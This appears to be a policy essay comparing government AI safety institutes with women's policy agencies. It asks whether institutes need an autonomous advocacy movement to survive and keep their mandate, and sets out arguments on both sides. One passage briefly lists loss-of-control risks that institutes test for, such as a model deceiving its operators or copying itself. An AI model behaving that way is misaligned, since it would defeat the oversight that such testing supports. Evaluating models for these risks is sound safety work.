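# Do government AI safety institutes need an independent movement behind them? The comparison with women's policy agencies

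## Women's policy agencies, AI safety institutes and the question that links them

Women's policy agencies are government bodies formally charged with advancing women's status or gender equality. They range from full ministries to small advisory offices, and most countries have one. AI safety institutes, the first of which date from 2023, are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems, research the risks and advise governments, usually without regulatory powers. Since the 1980s political scientists have asked when a women's policy agency can change policy, and how far that depends on a women's movement outside the state. If their answers carry over, an AI safety institute may need the backing of an autonomous movement, meaning organised advocacy that is not created, run or controlled by the state, a political party or the AI industry.

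The question matters in practice because a new government can rename, underfund or redirect an institute that its predecessor set up. The US institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, opened as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a story from the news site The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The office still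 exists, but it is unclear whether it can still do what its founders wanted.

No study appears to have directly tested the comparison with women's policy agencies. The case for it is an argument by analogy between two literatures, and its strength depends on how similar AI safety institutes are to those agencies.

### Women's policy agencies

Bell, Byrne and colleagues, in a report for the research service BRIDGE, trace the idea of women's policy agencies to 1962, when the UN Commission on the Status of Women first saw value in national commissions that would recommend improvements in women's position. The main push came in 1975, when the first World Conference on Women, in Mexico City, called on governments to set up "national machineries", the UN's term for these agencies. They would argue for attention to women's advancement, give policy direction, do research and build alliances. By 1985,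 127 UN member states had some form of national machinery, and by 2004 at least 165 countries did, according to the UN Division for the Advancement of Women's *The Role of National Mechanisms in Promoting Gender Equality* (2005).

Those totals show how widely the form spread, but little else. The UN defines a national machinery as the body a government recognises as responsible for promoting the status of women, so a government could join the list by naming an office of any size. Jahan (2005), in *The Role of National Mechanisms in Promoting Gender Equality*, a background paper for the same UN meeting, described the early machineries as often short of staff and money, with unclear mandates, and frequently moved between parts of government. Jahan had to rely mainly on 134 governments' reports about themselves for evidence of later achievements, and complained of the lack of independent research.

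The early agencies were women's ministries, or departments, bureaus and desks inside other ministries. Later many countries added equality commissions, parliamentary committees or an ombudsperson. Their legal basis varies too. McBride and Mazur's *Gender Machineries Worldwide*, written for the World Bank's 2012 *World Development Report*, lists formal statutes, executive decrees and bureaucratic rules, and notes that some observers expect agencies established by statute to withstand changes in political leadership. The reasoning is that an agency created by decree can be abolished by another decree. The usual remedy, which also comes up with AI safety institutes, is codification, which means putting an existing body into statute so that the executive alone cannot abolish it.

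The agencies' main job also changed. At first many of them ran projects for women. At the 1995 World Conference in Beijing, governments gave them the main job of "gender mainstreaming", which means getting every ministry to weigh the effects of its policies on women and men. An agency with that job can advise the finance ministry but seldom has the power to overrule it. In 1999 the UN commission agreed that the effectiveness and durability of national machineries depended heavily on, among other things, their "accountability to women". This was the judgement of diplomats rather than a research finding, but it made accountability to a constituency outside the state part of the official standard for a good agency.

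Australians coined the word "femocrat", a blend of "feminist" and "bureaucrat", for the feminists who went to work in these offices. As civil servants, femocrats answered to a minister, but activists outside expected them to deliver what the movement wanted and could be suspicious of anyone on a government salary.

### From "state feminism" to an alliance

The political scientist Helga Hernes coined the term "state feminism", for feminism pursued through government, in Norway in the mid-1980s. Harpviken (2020) recalls in *PRIO's State Feminist* that it was then controversial to suggest that the state could be an ally in the struggle for women's rights. Many feminists saw the state as another institution run by men for men. In the 1987 book *Welfare State and Woman Power*, Hernes argued that the Scandinavian countries could become woman-friendly, meaning in part that the state "would not force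 harder choices on women than on men". Even this earliest version of the thesis paired a movement with a government office. Siim and Borchorst, in *Women friendly welfare states revisited*, attribute the result to the combination of women mobilising politically from below and governments building gender equality into institutions from above.

The meaning of "state feminism" then changed. *State Feminism since the 1980s* (Mazur and McBride, 2007) describes three stages. Scholars first used the term loosely for all sorts of state activity on women's issues, then associated it with the study of women's policy agencies. In the third stage, the Research Network on Gender Politics and the State narrowed it to women's policy agencies acting as allies of women's movement activists to win policy goals and open policymaking to women and their interests. Twenty scholars founded the network in Leiden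 in 1995, and it grew to 38 researchers from 16 countries before it finished in 2012.

Under the narrow definition, state feminism is an alliance between agency and movement, so it cannot exist without a movement. Because this is true by definition, it is not evidence that an agency needs a movement. The evidence has to come from cases that show how often agencies with no movement partner achieved anything and how often agencies with a strong partner failed.

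### AI safety institutes

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British one back to the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then the AI Safety Institute. It has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The United States also announced its institute in November 2023, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the two would work "in lockstep", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Japan followed in February 2024. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that ten countries and the European Union then agreed on an international network of institutes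 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In mid-2026, AISI announced a closer partnership with an Australian counterpart and a joint statement with Germany.

The Mexico City conference gave governments a template for women's policy agencies, which they copied quickly, and the Bletchley summit did roughly the same for AI safety institutes.

The founding document of the British institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three tasks.

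- Testing. The institute examines advanced systems for abilities that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, for harm to society, for safeguards that a determined user can break, and for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model before its developer releases it.
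- Research. The institute works on better tests, and on ways to make AI safer that companies and universities neglect.
- Sharing information. The institute passes findings between governments, companies, academics and the public, who take part voluntarily.

Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, propose nearly the same three functions for institutes in general. Araujo and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, into research, standards and cooperation, and treat testing as central to all three.

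None of these lists includes the power to compel anyone. The British government said at the outset that its institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Companies choose whether to give the institutes access to their models, and on what terms. Variengien and Martinet warn that the usual access, through the same interface that a company's customers use, may be too limited for thorough testing. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which does some of the same work as an institute but is also a regulator, with legal powers to request information from developers and impose sanctions.

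An ordinary institute therefore depends on both a minister, who controls its mandate and budget, and the AI companies, which control its access to the systems it studies. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Women's policy agencies also depended on ministers for their mandates and budgets, but for the most part they did not depend on companies for access to what they studied.

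The staff also differ. The institutes' closest equivalents to femocrats are researchers such as Paul Christiano, who pioneered a method of training AI on human feedback and joined the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who contributed to several lines of safety research and joined the British one. They came from a research field, and it is debatable whether it counts as a movement.

### The analogy as an argument

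Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Women's policy agencies depend on the government of the day for their mandate, money, staff and place in the administration.
2. Agencies in that position have won policy gains mainly where an autonomous women's movement pressed from outside and worked with them.
3. AI safety institutes are in the same position, and they resemble women's policy agencies in whatever makes premise 2 true.
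4. So AI safety institutes will win policy gains mainly where an autonomous AI safety movement presses from outside and works with them.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. People who think an institute needs a movement accept all three premises. They mainly emphasize the dependence that all three involve, arguing that an office without voters, legal powers or outside allies has nothing to bargain with when a minister loses interest.

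People who think an institute does better without a movement mostly reject premise 3. They think an institute's influence comes from technical credibility and the goodwill of companies, and that a loud public ally could damage both. The description of the institutes by Araujo and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government has probably helped institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse risk tougher enforcement later. That threat is stronger when the public is pressing for regulation, and a movement could supply that pressure. But they also think the institutes have avoided political complications because they lack regulatory powers, and a movement would bring some of those complications back.

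Sceptics can also dispute premise 2. Perhaps the agencies that did well succeeded because of a sympathetic party in office, a strong legal basis or a capable director, and the movement just happened to be there at the time. In a 2004 review for the UN of research on what makes women's agencies effective, Goetz used the heading "No clear pattern yet". The review predates the dataset that the Research Network on Gender Politics and the State released in 2007, so it does not settle the matter, but it is a reason not to treat premise 2 as common knowledge.

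Another doubt is whether the conclusion is useful. It could be true but of little help to anyone running an institute if there is no independent AI safety movement, or only a small one that depends on industry money.

The word "mainly" in premise 2 also limits the conclusion. As worded, the argument supports only the claim that a movement is helpful, meaning that it improves an institute's odds of success. To conclude that a movement is needed, meaning that no institute succeeds without one, we would have to replace "mainly" with "only" and defend that stronger premise. A single clear success without a movement would refute the claim that one is needed. The claim that a movement is helpful can survive a few counterexamples, but supporting it takes a comparison of many cases with and without a movement. A third possible claim is that a strong movement is sufficient for an institute to succeed,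 and one failure despite such a movement would refute it.

### Four measures of success

Scholars of women's policy agencies never agreed on what the agencies should achieve or how to tell whether they had achieved it. For AI safety institutes, four measures of success cover most of what people on either side care about.

The first is survival, meaning that the body still exists, under whatever name, with staff and a budget. The second is whether it keeps its safety mandate, meaning that its official job still includes looking for dangerous abilities and loss of control, and its staff spend their time on this. The third is influence. Most institutes cannot block a release, so influence means that a company fixes or delays a model, or a minister changes a policy, because of what the institute found. The fourth is whether the institute can publish findings that embarrass a company whose cooperation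 it needs or the government that pays for it.

An institute can do well on one measure and badly on another. According to reports from autumn 2026, the American institute passes the first measure but, for now, fails the fourth. The measures can also conflict. A director who fears for the budget may keep the office open by withholding an awkward report, but an institute that publishes such a report may lose a company's cooperation and access to its next model.

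The research on women's agencies is more relevant to some of the four measures than to others. The network followed policy debates and asked how far agencies helped movements get what they wanted from them, which is closest to the third measure. Whether a movement can keep an office open, or keep it honest, after a hostile government arrives is a separate question, and a movement that is good at winning policy debates may be unable to do either.

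## The case that an institute needs a movement outside the state

People who think an AI safety institute needs a movement often point to politicians who agree that AI is dangerous but do nothing about it. In February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI, which wants a treaty to pause the most advanced AI development, held a conference at the European Parliament. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes runs PauseAI, and the article also asks for donations. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians hold back because acting on AI risk means opposing an industry that governments are courting, and gains them nothing from voters who never write to them about it.

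An institute's staff are in a weaker position than a member of parliament. They cannot campaign, and the minister who would have to defend their budget faces the same incentives as Bricmont.

### The triangle of empowerment

Research on women's policy offers a model of the alliance that these advocates want. *Women's Movements and Public Policy in Europe, Latin America, and the Caribbean*, a 1998 collection of case studies, calls it the "triangle of empowerment". Its corners are the women's movement, feminist politicians and feminist civil servants, and each group needs something that the other two have. Activists can make demands in public and bring people out to support them, politicians can vote on laws and budgets, and civil servants know the procedures and draft the text.

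Beatrice Halsaa's study of Norway is one of the cases. In the opening chapter, Vargas and Wieringa describe the Norwegian movement's main success as the large number of women in national politics after the introduction of quotas. Many women from the core of the movement also took jobs in politics or the civil service. This brought the movement, politicians and civil servants closer together and opened new possibilities for action, but it also turned the movement's demands into bureaucratic issues and risked watering them down. They add that newly appointed officials often lacked the feminist commitment of those who had come straight from the movement. They conclude that women need both autonomous and formal political space, and that each strengthens the other.

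A related model, Alison Woodward's "velvet triangle", adds academic experts. Ahrens's *Velvet triangles and more* follows one in the European Union that linked European Commission officials, women in the European Parliament, activists and academics. This alliance mobilised around the 1995 Beijing conference and got gender mainstreaming into the Treaty of Amsterdam two years later. It then loosened, and in 2010 the Commission moved gender equality to a department with no history of working with such groups, after which ties weakened and funding shrank.

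Ahrens's example of the lost power is a reform of maternity leave that the Commission proposed and national governments blocked. The Commission withdrew it in 2015. But the same case also shows a drawback of outside pressure. The European Women's Lobby and the trade unions had persuaded a parliamentary committee to extend the proposal, and the extension hardened the governments' resistance.

Bohn and Levy report in *Evaluating Strategic Political Partnerships* that several such triangles in Brazil grew stronger after 2002, while the number of policies favourable to women increased. But the movement was working closely with the federal government in those years, so the sceptics' explanation, that a sympathetic party was in office, also fits.

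In AI policy, the institutes' staff fill the civil servants' corner, and groups such as PauseAI fill the movement's. The politicians' corner was almost empty at first. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* compares the first AI protests of 2023 with the campaigns against genetically modified crops, and identifies the lack of political allies as a key hindrance. The corner is less empty now. Da Rui and Fournes report that 60 policymakers signed an open letter from PauseAI's British chapter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Woodward's extra corner, the experts, is probably the strongest in AI, since some of the field's most famous scientists have warned about the risks.

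However, these corners may not be very separate. Bereni and Revillard (2018) observe that research on state feminism has helped blur the line between social movements and the state. The line is also blurry in AI because many of the people who advocate caution work for governments or AI companies. If officials, experts and activists all come from one small professional circle, the triangle provides little independent pressure.

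### How a movement could protect an agency

A minister who wants to close an institute weighs the money saved and the goodwill of industry against the trouble closure would cause. With no organised public, that trouble may amount to a few critical articles. A movement can add to it when members hear of the plan and write to their representatives, who then question the minister and make them defend the decision in public. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, the idea that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They argue that the letters need not be eloquent, because representatives read them as a sign of who will remember the issue at the next election.

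Fear of a public row is most likely to deter a minister from an open act such as abolition. But a minister can also weaken an institute without announcing anything, by not filling the director's post or by letting staff leave. The fear therefore protects an institute's survival more than its mandate, and may even push a hostile minister towards these quieter methods.

Protecting the mandate depends more on who sets the goals, because officials mostly work on what ministers ask for. In Finland after 2015, the new government's programme was the first in 20 years without gender equality goals, and ministers told the Gender Equality Unit to write a short plan with only a few objectives. Elomäki, Kantola and colleagues found in *Changing Feminist Politics in a ‘Strategic State’* that feminist officials adapted "without visible resistance". The plan left out the unit's own analysis of existing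 inequalities and sidelined long-standing aims such as the equal sharing of care.

In the 1970s, Norway's Labour Party proposed a moderate equality law, and radical feminists at the University of Oslo attacked it as too limited and passive. According to Predelli, Halsaa and colleagues (2009), in *Issues of Problem-Representations, Framing, Claims-Making and Resonance in Women's Movements*, the final law was a compromise, but the movement managed to broaden its scope. The 1978 Gender Equality Act applied to every sector of life, including the family, and exempted only the internal affairs of religious communities. An AI movement outside government could similarly broaden the mandate of an institute whose minister wants it to study only cyberattacks. Campaigners can demand work on loss of control, and a sympathetic legislator can try to write it into the mandate. The institute's staff would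 find it awkward to ask for this themselves.

Outside pressure can also give officials something to bargain with. The European Community's founding treaty had an article on equal pay, but it had little practical effect until Eliane Vogel-Polsky, a Belgian lawyer, took cases about it to the European Court of Justice. As Ahrens recounts, feminists inside the Commission then used the rulings to start a series of directives on equal opportunities at work. National governments faced pressure from both above and below, which the political scientist Anna van der Vleuten calls a "pincer". The threat of tougher rules probably already helps AI safety institutes negotiate access, and a movement could strengthen it. That threat is weaker than Vogel-Polsky's, because she had a treaty article and a court to enforce it.

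The fourth mechanism is publicity. If an institute finds that a popular model is dangerous and the minister delays the report, staff who value their jobs will probably keep quiet. A campaign group that knows about the test can ask for the results, brief legislators and journalists, and publicize the delay. The minister may then decide that publishing is less embarrassing than further delay. Ahrens notes that equality groups in the EU increasingly acted as outside watchdogs once their inside positions had weakened.

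AI watchdogs have a harder job than women's groups, which can gather evidence of unequal pay without help from a ministry. Testing an unreleased model takes special access, so campaigners would have to rely on leaks or on a fixed publication schedule that makes a missing report easy to spot. Legal independence may achieve some of what advocates want from a movement. In Finland, the Gender Equality Unit complied with its instructions, while the Ombudsman for Equality, an independent authority, went beyond its usual job of supervising compliance with the law and drew attention to equality problems more widely.

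Finally, a movement can keep pressing an issue until a more sympathetic government takes office. Vargas and Wieringa describe women's movements in Latin America that developed under the dictatorships of the 1970s and became a key force in the return to democracy. In Finland, a Feminist Party, new associations and a feminist network in parliament appeared during the 2010s. The older women's organisations fared worse, partly because they had worked through the state's equality bodies and lost influence when those bodies did. This is a reason for a movement to stay independent of the institute it is supposed to protect.

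The evidence is less clear elsewhere. Norwegian feminists united during the conservative wave of the 1980s, but Predelli and colleagues partly credit initiatives by the state's equality bodies, so the agencies and the movement helped each other. In Spain, the feminist movement was quiet under the conservative government of 1996 to 2004. That government twice rejected a Socialist bill on gender violence, and a gender violence law passed in 2004, when the Socialists were back in office. Predelli and colleagues say that women's organisations lobbied for many of the legal changes of that period but that their impact is hard to assess. Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon compared many countries and found that those with strong autonomous movements tend to have stronger policies on violence against women.

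### Who wants a mass movement on AI

Much of the published argument starts from disappointment with what activists call the "inside game". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from November 2025, describes it as seeking change from jobs in AI companies, government and think tanks. The article credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act, but calls the gains fragile because President Trump rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

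Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report quoted by Transformer. It called most advocacy on AI "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements may be well suited to AI because the technology develops quickly and unpredictably and affects so much, and that they could press companies and policymakers to show the caution the public wants. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that groups in the climate movement used very different tactics but succeeded because they agreed on one goal. AI has no such shared goal yet. Screenwriters on strike over AI clauses, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence want different things.

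NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) proposes linking such groups and demanding AI better aligned with human values, rather than rejecting AI altogether. The Waging Nonviolence version (2025) lists five ingredients a movement needs, beginning with a shared grievance, and concedes that people were then more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. By April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

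Leicht opposes building a movement but gives a fair account of the case for one in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. In Leicht's account, some advocates think the public already cares about AI safety and needs a way to act on that concern, others think the public ought to care and needs persuading, and others believe that courting elites has stopped working. All of them conclude that AI safety needs a political constituency.

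Da Rui and Fournes come closest to the idea that a constituency keeps safeguards in place after governments adopt them. They draw on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs people in four roles: ordinary citizens who accept the cause, organisers, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser. It leaves most policy drafting to others and tries to create the conditions in which a policy "can pass and survive".

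### New laws and existing institutes

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by Da Rui and Fournes, is about getting AI policy passed, which is a different problem from keeping it in place. Its main evidence is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and protect whistleblowers. The AI companies fought it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Da Rui and Fournes argue that if even so mild a bill failed, policy work without a grassroots movement is futile. That goes too far, since California passed a lighter law on the most advanced models, SB 53, in 2025. They also concede that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but they think AI is different because the incentives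 to keep developing it are much stronger.

Protecting an institute is in some ways easier than winning a law. The institute already exists, and its defenders may need only to make one minister hesitate, whereas a new law needs a majority. In other ways it is harder, because campaigners have to keep watching after the news has moved on, and they have to care about budgets, appointments and overdue reports, which seldom draw large protests. A movement strong enough to win a statute for an institute would leave it less dependent on campaigners afterwards.

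The movement also might not want to defend the institute. Da Rui and Fournes say that a constituency worried about catastrophe would help any serious safety policy, but also that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and theirs is a pause. People who want development to stop may see little reason to support an institute that tests models so that companies can release them more safely. Some of them might think that its tests make the AI race look respectable. Women's policy agencies had less of this problem because they and the women's movement at least shared the broad aim of improving women's position.

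The main weakness of the case is that most of these writers draw on examples from other movements, and few discuss the institutes at all. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British chapter, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly. But Transformer notes that 20 years passed between the founding of the abolitionists' committee in 1787 and the act that banned the trade. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with raising the profile of home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes, although the protesters said they had failed. These cases suggest that protest can change the political agenda, but they offer little evidence on whether it can protect a small technical office from its own minister. Transformer does discuss the British institute, but as a success of insider influence,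 founded without a mass movement.

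## The case that an institute does better without one

People who doubt that an AI safety institute needs a movement make two claims, which rest on different evidence. The milder claim is that a movement is unnecessary because an institute can get protection from officials, legislators and companies. The stronger claim is that a movement does harm. Someone can accept the milder claim and still welcome a movement's help.

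### Protection through reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed an influential theory of how agencies win freedom from the politicians above them. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2020), first published in 2001, examines why the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture came to write new policy of their own between 1862 and 1928 while the Interior Department did not. Carpenter argues that middle-level officials in the two successful departments earned a reputation, among very different groups, for a service nobody else could provide. Politicians then found it politically risky to ignore their ideas.

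Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon break the theory into three conditions in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*. An agency needs goals distinct from those of politicians and interest groups. It needs the capacity to try out policies and carry them through. It also needs legitimacy, which comes from a "program coalition" of citizens and politicians who believe in its unique abilities and come from more than one party or interest.

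An agency needs supporters to meet these conditions, but they need not be a movement. Anthony Downs likewise argued in 1967, in a passage that Caughey and colleagues quote, that a bureau survives only while some group with influence over its resources finds its services worthwhile. The theory also allows for movements. Carpenter's history includes the farm lobby and the campaign against vice, and a movement could be part of an agency's coalition as long as the agency did not depend on it alone.

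Caughey and colleagues also collect cases that complicate this argument. A study of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency found that reputations are fragile and protect an agency only when they change what politicians need to do to win elections. This weakens the case for doing without a movement, because the people who admire an AI institute's technical work are few and have little electoral weight. Another study followed the US Army's Corps of Topographical Engineers, which gained some independence in the early nineteenth century by managing what politicians knew about remote territories, then lost it when the politics changed. An AI institute's main asset is also information that politicians cannot easily get elsewhere.

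Even the Post Office case is disputed. According to student notes archived as Wikisum's *Carpenter*, the political scientist Kernell thought that Congress wanted to close the smallest post offices and used the department to hide its part in the decision. If so, the department was doing what politicians wanted when it looked most independent.

### Who would miss an AI safety institute

The security services are the most obvious candidates. Even a government with no interest in AI safety as such wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering oversight of advanced models before release, an idea it had previously resisted. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) attributes the change to worries about cyberattacks and misuse, especially about Mythos, an Anthropic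 model that can find and exploit software flaws. At the same time, the American institute announced testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Its director, Chris Fall, defended them as a way to understand frontier AI "and its national security implications", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that a movement is unnecessary, since alarm about a model seems to have persuaded the administration to consider oversight after campaigners had failed to.

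An institute can also draw support from legislators and companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that rigorous testing has earned the American institute credibility with industry and government, and notes that members of both parties have introduced bills to codify it. In March 2025, according to Carvao's *From Safety to Secure Innovation*, OpenAI asked for a remodelled institute to serve as a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government. Companies have reason to want this, because dealing with one competent tester is less trouble than dealing with several less competent ones.

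An institute can also ally with other agencies. *Executive Coalition Building*, a study of dozens of American agencies over 17 years, found that agencies are most likely to form coalitions when they agree with each other and disagree with the president. The coalition signals to the politicians who oversee the agencies that a policy is efficient and worth keeping. An institute that runs its tests jointly with defence or energy officials would be harder to single out.

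So far this support has helped the American institute less than the theory predicts. The Federation of American Scientists calls its funding precarious and puts its budget at about a tenth of the British institute's. By mid-2026 it "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined", according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's most capable models and delayed an OpenAI release. People close to the president fought over those decisions among themselves. Caughey and colleagues cite a similar finding that closeness to the president protected officials in Mexico and Brazil from everyone else but gave them no power against the president.

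These supporters also want different things. In *Reputation and Public Administration*, Carpenter and Krause (2012) define an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs held across "multiple audiences". A security service may value tests for hacking and care little about loss of control. AI Now (2025), a research group critical of the industry, objected when the British institute moved closer to the defence ministry. A company would rather hear about a flaw in private. An institute that pleases both the security service and the company could survive for years with a narrow mandate and few published findings. Caughey and colleagues warn more generally that agencies that gain freedom from politicians often end up captured by some other interest.

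### Leicht's argument that a movement does harm

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, has made the fullest case that a movement is harmful. He first argued, in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Tech Policy Press, 2024), that safety advocates had endangered their own policies by their choice of allies. To rescue the EU's AI Act at the last minute, they sided with a broad civil society coalition whose demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, which made it easier to portray the bill as an attempt by groups with their own interests at stake to slow AI down. The bill's critics mostly kept opposing it even after substantial concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time.

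Leicht named the AI safety institutes as the main success of those years. They had built expertise while mostly staying out of party politics. When one had run into trouble, Leicht usually blamed its ties to something more contentious, such as the American institute's connection with President Biden's executive order. Leicht thought advocates might have done better to concentrate on funding the institutes and establishing them in law.

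In September 2025 Leicht extended the argument to mass movements in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht argues that a movement needs many members, but few people will join because of complicated arguments about loss of control. On this view, organisers have to recruit people who already worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies, and simplify the message until it suits them all.

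The organisers then find that they cannot redirect the movement. Members commit to specific demands and may see any change as a betrayal, but useful AI policy has to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move on from seat belts to speed limits because anyone could count road deaths. There is no agreed measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe that organisers could use to justify a similar change.

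Other causes can then take over the movement. Hostility to big business is easier to act on than worries about catastrophe, and Leicht expected the problem to get worse as the 2028 presidential election approached. Politicians could respond to a general demand for AI regulation with laws that do nothing for safety and still expect the movement's votes.

Finally, Leicht thinks a failed movement would destroy the public sympathy and expert credibility that safety advocates already have. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks public opposition to it carried weight because it looked spontaneous. If donors had been seen organising that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as a paid campaign posing as a popular one. The protesters' worst moments would also damage the reputations of moderate organisations, especially those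 with the same funders. Leicht accepts research showing that militants can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart.

Leicht would rather see narrow groups with causes of their own, such as the youth organisation Encode, which worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

The 2025 essay is about safety policy in general, so applying it to an institute takes an extra step. If voters and politicians come to see testing as part of a campaign, a government that dislikes the campaign has a reason to cut the testing. This is plausible, but Leicht gives no example of a mass movement causing this to happen to an institute. The closest case is the American one, where the institute was associated with a contentious executive order, not a mass movement.

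In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht argued that ideas backed by populists on both left and right put off the moderates whose votes are needed to enact them, and pointed out that moderate Democrats denounced the bill within hours. *Seductive Salience* (2026) added that once voters care strongly about AI, policy follows the economy and the public mood instead of the merits. It advised keeping policies that need precision "out of the limelight".

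In April someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Transformer reported that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, but this was the kind of association that Leicht had warned about. Transformer's article argued instead that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and noted that decades of climate activism had not produced the violence one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people.

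### Replies to Leicht

One reply is that opponents will organise regardless of what safety advocates do. Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. AI protests were still tiny then, so a mass movement can hardly have provoked it. Leicht could answer that the fight over SB 1047 had already roused the industry, though that bill was mild. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht concedes that campaigning is a rational response to companies that refuse all regulation, and urges the companies to compromise before advocates resort to it.

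This reply works better for laws than for institutes. A law imposes costs on companies, while an institute that offers voluntary testing may reduce their costs. Leicht observed in 2024 that new institutes met much less resistance than new regulation. An institute with no legal powers might therefore avoid opposition by keeping quiet.

An institute without a movement behind it could still lose its allies in industry and government. A company that supports an institute in private can stop without telling anyone. OpenAI's interest in a single point of contact in government presumably depends on how unpleasant the alternatives are, and would fade if Congress or the courts removed the threat of stricter rules. Security agencies could build their own testing teams. Leicht had complained in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that safety policy "lacks political leverage", and private goodwill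 alone seems unlikely to supply it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that show up will shape the result.

Campaigners also deny that a movement has to be partisan. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that polarisation like the climate movement's was something to avoid "at all costs", and that the group welcomes anyone who supports its proposals. The Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders bill. Leicht replies that such coalitions agree on what to stop but split over what to do instead.

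That answer partly supports the view that an institute needs an independent movement. Leicht thinks broad coalitions are good at stopping things, so they could help save an existing institute from abolition. By the same reasoning, they would be less useful in deciding which tests it should run.

The reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* disputes the prediction that a populist coalition would drop safety advocates' concerns. The Sanders bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against, among other things, existential risks. The bill as introduced includes those concerns, though Leicht expected the damage to come later, when legislators bargain over what can pass.

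*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. This should discourage organisers who hope that talking about AI will bring people out to protest, but it also counts against the fear that politicising AI must polarise people. Warnings of catastrophe might work differently from these economic messages.

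### What each side predicts when power changes hands

None of these writers predicts how an institute would fare under a new and unsympathetic government, but their arguments imply some predictions. The table lists these for each of the four measures of success.

| Measure | If a movement is needed | If a movement is unnecessary | If a movement is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | The institute closes or withers unless campaigners make that costly | It stays open if security officials, both parties and companies value it | It is safest when few voters have heard of it |
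| Safety mandate | It shrinks to what ministers and companies want | It lasts where influential supporters find the work useful | It lasts longest where safety is not a party issue |
| Influence | It fades once ministers lose interest | It follows the institute's technical reputation | It falls as campaign demands drown out technical advice |
| Unwelcome findings | They stop appearing unless outsiders demand them | They still reach officials, perhaps in private | Companies withhold access if findings feed a campaign |

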